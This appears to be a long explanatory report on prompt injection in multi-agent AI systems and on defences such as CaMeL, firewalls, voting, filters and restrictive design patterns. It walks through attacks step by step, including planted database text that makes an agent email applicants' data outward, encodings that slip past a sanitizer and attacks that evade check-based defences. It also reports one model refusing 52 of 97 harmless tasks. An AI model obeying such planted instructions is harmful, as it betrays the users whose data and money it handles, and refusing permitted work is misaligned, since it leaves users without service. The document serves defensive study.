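Not every injection spreads. In a small group-chat test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent revealed a secret, but the other two did not repeat it. In the same study, a prompt sent once to a coordinator using A2A failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five.

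### When each agent has its own protection

A company could respond by securing every agent separately. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested whether this is enough, using a design called CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model plans an agent's tool calls without seeing any outside text, and a second model with no tools processes that text. Planted instructions can't add steps to the plan because the planning model never reads them.

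One system had a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A user asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction.

1. The database agent fetched the records. Its plan was the same as it would have been without the planted text.
2. The coordinator had the records summarised, also according to plan, and pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent.
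3. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction. It added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

The coordinator's software had marked the summary as untrusted, but the mark was lost in the handoff. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it is a general weakness of systems in which a parent agent calls child agents as tools. If such a system has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, some legitimate instruction will let that data shape an agent's plan.

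The proof assumes that an agent can include one tool's result in its request to another tool. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, it can pass the result to the child in an instruction. If it has a parent, the parent can receive the result and send it back to the agent in a second request. The proof establishes that a route exists but does not estimate how often attackers will find it.

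In a benchmark with 949 attack attempts on each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. All the remaining successes were boundary laundering, and none occurred once agents had to send untrusted values through a separate channel.

The 12.9% average comes mostly from two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without CaMeL, the rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. This is progress, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse tasks in the test environment.

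### Four defences on one test system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured several attack routes and defences together in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents: a coordinator and specialists in retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each. Although the agents were prompted to reject unauthorized requests, attacks still made four of the six act outside their roles.

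The researchers then added four defences outside the prompts:

- Each message carried a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that had contributed to it.
- Software checked the format, length and content of text entering or leaving every agent, and looked for hidden instructions.
- Each agent could use only the tools that its role required.
- A monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

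| Route of attack | Success with prompts only | Best single defence | Success with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | Text checks: 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | Text checks: 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | Signatures and records: 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinator | 28% | Monitoring: 4.5% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall success rate of attacks fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four defences. Their figures by route imply an average of about 3.2%, so the 4.2% may be an error, but the improvement is large either way. No single defence worked well on every route, which is a good reason to combine them. The delay was modest, at about 225 milliseconds on a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, and the software that looked for instructions had a 2.3% false-alarm rate.

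A deceived agent can still sign a poisoned message, so much of the effect attributed to signatures may have come from the record of contributors. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the two.

The 4.2% figure may also not hold elsewhere. Paul and Nandy tested one system doing one job, running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. They reported the highest rate among the three, which makes the starting point look worse than it would with a typical model. But they refined the attacks against the prompts and then kept them fixed, so no attacker adapted to the four new defences. They cite a review in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

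### Seven agents vote

A system can require several agents to vote before it makes a payment. The number of bad votes this safeguard can tolerate depends on how the agents vote and why some of them fail.

Research on fault tolerance uses the term Byzantine for a component that may fail in any way, including by telling different things to different colleagues. For a group of n members that must agree by exchanging messages, the classical guarantee requires the number of faulty members, f, to satisfy

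f < n/3

With seven agents, n/3 is about 2.33, so the group can tolerate two faulty agents. Tolerating three would take ten. The reasoning for a network where messages may arrive late goes as follows:

1. Faulty agents may never answer, so an honest agent must be able to decide after hearing from n − f members.
2. The missing answers may belong to honest agents whose messages are late. Up to f of the answers that did arrive may therefore be false.
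3. This leaves at least n − 2f honest answers. They outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

If two of seven agents are faulty, an honest agent bases its decision on five answers, at least three of which come from honest agents. If three are faulty, it bases its decision on four answers, and as few as one may come from an honest agent.

A trusted program that waited for exactly one vote from each agent could do better, since four honest votes would outnumber three false ones. But the company would then depend on that program and on all four honest agents being right.

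Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens a majority vote. If each of the seven agents wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent invoices and their errors are independent, a majority wrongly approves only about 0.3% of them. If all seven fail on the same invoices, the majority wrongly approves 10%, as many as a single agent would. An attacker makes this worse by looking for an invoice that fools the model the agents share.

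*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) raises this objection to applying the classical bound to language models and proposes choosing voters partly by how often they have failed together. Using models from different companies helps, but the models may share much of their training text. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites work by Morante and colleagues that similarly concludes that the value of a majority vote depends on the correlation between the voters' errors.

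If seven different models all take the bank account number from a thief's PDF, they have only one source. Checking that number against the signed contract would be more useful than adding an eighth model to the vote.

The number of faulty agents may also change during an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed, known number, whereas planted text can spread from one agent to the next. Honest mistakes also count as faults, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) assumes that the other agents cannot tell them from attacks.

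Better ways of combining agents' answers can still help. In an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), one method chose the correct answer with up to six faulty agents, its theoretical limit. This worked only because the honest agents' answers were good enough.

### What the research covers

In a September 2026 review, Yang and colleagues sort the harm into seven kinds of system failure. They cover 197 works, of which 115 had passed peer review or received at least ten citations. They used the other 82 mainly to identify newer ideas. The examples in the table apply their categories to the invoice system.

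| System failure | Example | Direct evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Influence spreads beyond the agent it entered | Planted text passes from the reader to the payments agent | Substantial for spread, less for recovery |
| Agents stop being independent | The analyst checks an invoice against the reader's note about it | Substantial |
| A group decision becomes unreliable | One deceived agent persuades the others to approve | Substantial |
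| The system's goal changes | Agents come to put fast payment ahead of checking | Limited |
| Information reaches the wrong party | A reply to one supplier contains another's prices | Substantial, but limited for leaks through timing or network traffic |
| Authority exceeds its original purpose | A request to read an invoice leads to a change of bank account | Substantial |
| Shared resources stop working | One agent's messages block the other four | Limited, with one direct study |

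Evidence about changed goals is lacking, even though many benchmarks let agents influence one another. Few of them define a goal that the system must keep and then show that interaction changed it in a lasting way. An agent that changes its answer after a discussion has not necessarily changed its goal, because it may just have been persuaded by a good argument.

Yang and colleagues also audited the 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate security. The set of agents stayed fixed in 42 of them, and in the other two, agents could create new agents under a single administrator. The results therefore provide little evidence about open networks where other companies' agents join and leave.

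Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different things. One might count agents that repeat a planted message and another complete runs that end in harm, so a 60% rate would mean different things in each. Twenty works recorded full traces of what the agents did, but only one included an explicit map of how each event depended on earlier ones. A trace without such a map can show that a theft followed a planted note without showing that the note caused it.

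### Do several agents make the problem worse?

A failure in a multi-agent system may have little to do with the number of agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish four possibilities:

- An inherited effect would remain much the same with a single agent. If one agent with every tool would also have paid the thief, the handoffs are not to blame.
- An amplified effect can occur with one agent, but interaction makes it more likely, more harmful or longer lasting.
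- A composition-induced effect appears only when harmless-looking parts come together.
- A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a relationship between agents, such as secret cooperation between two that are supposed to check each other.

Researchers need different comparisons to tell these effects apart. For inherited and amplified effects, they can run the same attack on a single agent, but only six of the 21 evaluations in the audit that studied such effects did so. Where no meaningful single-agent version exists, they can keep the group of agents and change only the relationship in question, as 12 of 36 evaluations did. (Some evaluations belong to both sets.) *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is a good model for studying composition because it compares a clean system with systems that contain either half of an attack and with one that contains both.

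Dividing work among agents may also make a system safer. An agent that reads email but can't send money gives an attacker less to exploit than one that does both, and a second agent may notice what the first missed. Protecting each agent separately may also help. When Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to each agent, the OMNI-LEAK attack failed in all five trials.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave the same harmful tasks to single agents and to several arrangements of agents, keeping the model and scoring constant. The table shows how often GPT-4o systems completed the harmful tasks.

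| Arrangement | Browser tasks (100) | Coding tasks (160) | Desktop tasks (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists without a coordinator | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

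Dividing the work usually led to more harmful tasks being completed, but not always. On browser tasks, adding one executor reduced the number completed from ten to five, a drop that could be chance. Splitting the work between two specialists raised it to 38, which is much too large an increase to be chance. Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists saw only harmless-looking fragments, while agents without a coordinator could see the whole task and refuse it.

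Sharing more information didn't reliably help, though. Shared memory reduced harmful coding from 20.6% to 15.0% in the group without a coordinator, but increased it from 17.5% to 23.8% in the group with a coordinator and four specialists. The model also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, and none of the coding tasks.

In these experiments, a malicious user openly made harmful requests, so the results may not apply to attacks planted in text the agents read. An agent that sees the whole task is better able to refuse a harmful request, but it may also read more text from untrusted sources.

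The invoice company could answer the question for its own system by sending the same malicious invoices to one agent with all the tools and to the five agents, using the same model and payment limits. It should count completed thefts, since a planted sentence that stops at the coordinator causes no loss. If the single agent loses money just as often, rearranging the handoffs is unlikely to help much. If the five agents lose money more often, the company can change one handoff at a time, for example by letting the reader pass on only an amount, a date and an account number, and see which change reduces the losses.

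## Defences in the model and in filters around it

Changing a handoff limits where planted text can go, but it doesn't make the agents harder to fool. Developers therefore also train models to ignore planted instructions and put filters around them to catch attacks that the training doesn't stop. Attacks almost never succeed on some tests of the newest models, but they succeed far more often when the attacker has time to adapt to the defence.

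### How the defences work

In instruction ranking, developers train a model to give some sources of text more authority than others. Wallace and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the user's request and then anything the agent reads. Developers train the model on conversations in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. An instruction in a supplier's PDF that the agent reads should then have no authority. But an attacker can make low-ranked text look like a system prompt.

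Developers can also collect injections that have worked and train a model to continue with the user's task when it encounters them. However, the model may learn to resist only those injections.

Marking changes the prompt but not the model. Spotlighting, for example, puts special characters around outside text. Microsoft uses it in its products, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, in case the model is no longer following it. Both add little overhead and work with any model, but the model can still ignore the marks or the reminder.

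A detector is a separate classifier, usually a small model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can screen the user's input, a tool's result or the agent's output, and the software withholds any text the detector flags. Many detectors classify text without information about the agent's task. This seriously limits them, because "update the account details before paying" may be a reasonable instruction from accounts staff but an attempted theft when it comes from a supplier.

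A firewall goes further and rewrites the text. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two firewalls, each of them an LLM that cannot call tools:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. The Minimizer receives the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes any private information that the tool doesn't need.
2. The tool runs with the reduced arguments.
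3. The Sanitizer receives the user's task, the details of the call and the tool's result. It removes anything that looks like a planted instruction.
4. The agent sees only the cleaned result.

In the invoice system, the Minimizer might remove one supplier's prices from an email to another supplier, and the Sanitizer might delete a planted sentence from a PDF before the reader agent sees it. The Sanitizer would be much less likely to delete a false bank account number, because the number is just data.

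### Measuring safety and usefulness together

A test of a defence has to measure usefulness as well as safety, because an agent that refuses every task is safe but has no value. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measures both on simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. It combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in 949 pairs and plants the attacks in data that the agent reads. Researchers report three figures: the share of tasks that the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate.

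Bhagwatkar and colleagues obtained these results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
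| Sanitizer | 67.7% | 69.2% | 0.02% |
| Both firewalls | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped nearly all attacks. Adding the Minimizer improved safety almost not at all and made the agent considerably less useful, because it sometimes removed information that the task needed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the overall trade-off as the best so far, but even the Sanitizer alone raised the share of ordinary tasks that failed from about one in six to about one in three. The effect on usefulness depends on the task. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer conversations, the agent completed slightly more tasks with the Sanitizer than without it. The detector stopped every attack there too, but the agent then completed only 6.9% of its tasks, down from 51.7%.

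These results look good enough to settle the matter, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that this is partly because the benchmarks are too easy. They found several faults:

- Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information that the task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent was bound to fail whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Some scoring rules also failed an agent for sending one message too many. Repairing both kinds of fault raised task completion under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% in one comparison.
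- Agent Security Bench forced malicious tools into the agent's selection and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the success rate dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%.
- InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, so a defence that made the agent useless could still get a perfect score.

Most importantly, the attacks were fixed templates. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got an attack past their own Sanitizer by writing it in an uncommon encoding. They showed this for only one pair of tasks, so the result shows that the Sanitizer can fail, but not how often it would.

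This design has a further problem in multi-agent systems, because the firewalls rely on the user's task being trustworthy. That is reasonable for an agent that takes requests from accounts staff, but the payments agent takes its requests from the coordinator, and those requests may already contain text from a supplier. A Sanitizer beside the payments agent would then check tool results against a poisoned task, similar to how CaMeL's planning model read a poisoned request in the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

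### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew the defence they were facing. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and try an improved version. They also ran an attack contest with more than 500 people.

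Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the owner's restrictions, and the rest target prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
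| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the two marking methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Attacks that imitated a system prompt often beat the trained models, and instruction ranking probably has the same weakness. Successful attacks on the detectors often looked like ordinary office procedure, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

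The secret checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, planted text probably caused them. The automated search found attacks that worked in the real run but didn't trigger the same tool calls in the second, even when the search had no information about the check.

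Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break a defence, regardless of the effort required. They gave their attackers large computing budgets, and those attacking detectors could see the detector's confidence score after each try. A thief who emails invoices to a company gets far less feedback. However, the human participants also had limited information and feedback, and they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

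### More training attacks, weaker agents

Training on known attacks may not protect a model against new ones, and a November 2026 experiment suggests that adding more attacks can backfire when they are too alike. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

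The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and then tried three attacks that were new to both copies. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks (47.5%) for the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 (27.5%) for the other. A difference of eight tasks is weak evidence, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups.

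The researchers think repetition is at least partly to blame. Once an attack tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse it with different wording, and both tools measured variety by wording. Thousands of attacks may therefore contain only a few techniques. Their alternative, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

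A buyer who hears that a vendor has trained its agent on thousands of attacks should therefore ask how many different techniques they represent.

### What developers report for current models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is the most useful one here because it specifies the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards. Its figures are one release old, since Anthropic has replaced the model with Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

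The results cover two safeguards. Probes check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. Both models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before answering.

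| Test | Tries per scenario | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
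| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in the coding and computer tests after training on the test scenarios. The browsing attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguards were probes in the first three tests and auto mode in the last.

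The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios and the same models. The only difference is that Gray Swan trained the newer attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the success rate against an unprotected Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. Anthropic thinks the newer attacker had a much greater advantage than a real one would have, since it could practise on the exact scenarios. That is a reasonable objection to treating 90% as a forecast, but the older figure is still misleading, because it would have looked like a strong result to anyone who had seen only that test.

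The coding results also suggest a risk in combining filters, because one meant to prevent misuse apparently gave attackers an easier target. When a separate classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the newer coding test on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since some of the requests that the classifier diverted might have succeeded against it too.

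Comparisons between companies are harder. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that worked in public contests. Without safeguards specific to injection, Fable 5.1 fell for 0.1% with one try and 1.0% with fifteen. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% with fifteen tries, and most were between 24% and 53%. However, the attacks do not adapt to the model being tested, and the benchmark changes over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after fifteen tries for Opus 5 when it came out. In the September card, the rate was 4.8%, after 670 attacks and nine scenarios were added and the tests changed how they handled blocked requests.

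For the other current models, the published evidence is less detailed:

- Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, so the Opus 5 columns above are a rough guide. The same card reports that it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison.
- GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Higher is better here, so the second score implies a failure rate of 2.87%. That can't be set beside Anthropic's rates without knowing the attacker and the number of tries. OpenAI's score for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that it already knew, as VentureBeat pointed out.
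- For Gemini 4, the security vendor behind PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on the Gemini 4 Carbon model. This may mean that the model is unusually robust, or that the other benchmarks are weak.

Small models also need to resist hidden commands, because a company may well use one for the cheap, repetitive work of reading emails. Anthropic's budget model Claude Haiku 5.5 is much better at ignoring such commands than its predecessor, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

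### A hundred tries at 1%

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a p = 1% chance of success and the attacker makes n = 100 independent tries, the chance that every try fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. Keeping the total risk over 100 tries below 1% would require a success rate of about 0.01% per try.

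Real tries aren't independent, as the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. VentureBeat reported that a single try against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer without safeguards. At that rate, the formula gives a near-certain chance of success within 200 tries, but the measured figure was 78.6%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. The formula is more accurate when rates are low and tries are few. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single try against Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time. The formula gives 5.8% after fifteen tries, and the measured figure was 4.8%.

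Repeated attempts against one company may also alert its staff. But an attacker can instead send the same email to a thousand companies, and at a 1% success rate ten of them would lose money on average. The actual number could be far from ten if all thousand use the same model with similar instructions, because the email may then fail everywhere or work nearly everywhere.

### When a low rate is low enough

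The developers mostly treat these defences as a first layer. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Around the same time, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the rate of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser from 7.6% to 1.4%, against an adaptive attacker allowed 100 tries per environment, but it wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

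The case for relying on them more has since become stronger. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. With Opus 5, it fell to zero across 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers.

No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is impressive, but the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is also weak evidence about attacks of a different kind. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

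Whether an attack success rate is low enough depends mainly on how much harm one successful attack would do. Suppose a company receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and 0.1% of them, about one a year, manipulate its agent. If the agent only sorts emails into folders, somebody loses a few minutes, and the company can reasonably rely on a good model with a detector. If the agent schedules transfers, the same rate means roughly one theft a year. Filters are still useful there because they reduce how many attacks reach later controls, but the limit on which accounts can receive money has to hold even when an attack manipulates the model.

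In a multi-agent system, an agent's own permissions are a poor measure of the harm an attacker could do by fooling it. The reader agent can only open a mailbox, but the payments agent relies on the account numbers and amounts that the reader passes on. A planted sentence that fools the reader could therefore cost as much as one that fools the payments agent directly.

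## Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

A payment limit can hold while an attacker controls the model only if the software around the model enforces it. Several designs apply this idea to all of an agent's actions. Their builders assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so the designs set what the agent may do before it reads any untrusted text.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, such as sending an email or moving money. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models, so builders have to give up some flexibility.

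### A planner that never reads the email

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes things between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

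1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as a variable and tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as a second variable.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show the second variable to the user.

A command planted in an email never reaches the model that can use tools. Willison allows one exception, for answers the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

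Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Users can also bypass it by pasting a stranger's text into their own request.

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed out another gap in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

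### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for restricting an agent, including Willison's. They differ in how much the agent can still do and how much an attacker can still influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can do only what its developers listed |
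| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Planted text can change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Planted text can change the values that the quarantined model returns |
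| Code, then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, which can call quarantined models | The same values remain open to manipulation |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Instructions in the data that comes back |

In the paper's example of map-reduce, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also holds the email tool, a planted instruction could make it send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A planted instruction can still make the model count a malicious file as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved that by writing an invoice.

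The stricter patterns can remove abilities that made the agent attractive. For example, a database agent that never sees its query results can't try another query when those results don't answer the question.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for a proposed design. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

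- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only with a person's approval or another reliable check. For instance, an email assistant with all three could keep its access to the inbox and to strangers' messages, but send replies only to trusted recipients or after a person has read the draft.

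The rule is easy to misapply when a system has several agents. In the invoice system, the reader opens strangers' emails and has access to a private mailbox, but can't send anything outside. The payments agent can reach the bank and move money, but opens no emails. Each agent has only two of the three properties, so each passes. But the supplier's text goes from the reader to the payments agent, so the system as a whole has all three. Meta says the aim is to break the path from untrusted input through sensitive access to an outside effect, so the rule should apply to that whole path.

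Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule covers the worst results of prompt injection, but a design that follows it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

### How CaMeL checks a plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) deals with the wrong-address problem through CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds labels that record where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

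1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, send the reminder to that address.
2. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. It labels the text with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
3. The quarantined model returns something in the form of an email address. It can report that it lacks information, but it can't tell the planning model what else it wants.
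4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow the email only if the recipient is already trusted. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

Planted text can still change the address at the third step, but the policy catches the change at the fifth step because the label depends on where the address came from, not on whether it looks plausible.

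CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Unlike the capabilities Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler, they describe a piece of data, and the policy uses them to decide where the data may go.

According to Aktagon's summary, *CaMeL* (2026), CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 300 to zero. The few attacks that still succeeded on other models changed what the agent wrote but sent no data anywhere, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent attacks of that kind. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67%, possibly from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

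In other researchers' tests, CaMeL still resisted attacks but did much worse on ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The competing system presented in the same paper completed 59. *MetaPermit* (2026), which also proposes an alternative, found that much of CaMeL's low attack success rate came from runs in which the attack failed but the agent also failed to complete its task. In 4,706 of 5,581 such runs, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls.

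Much of this variation probably comes from the planning model, which has to write a complete, correct program before it has seen any data. Some models are bad at this. *MetaPermit* used MiniMax-M2.7 throughout and describes its figures as out-of-the-box performance. Aktagon reports that success on AgentDojo's travel tasks rose from 25% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 75% with Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to CaMeL. A company considering CaMeL should therefore test it with its own model and tasks.

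### FIDES and the label on the conversation

Microsoft's FIDES uses the same principles but lets the planning model read untrusted data when necessary. As described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), it gives every value an integrity label, which marks the value as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

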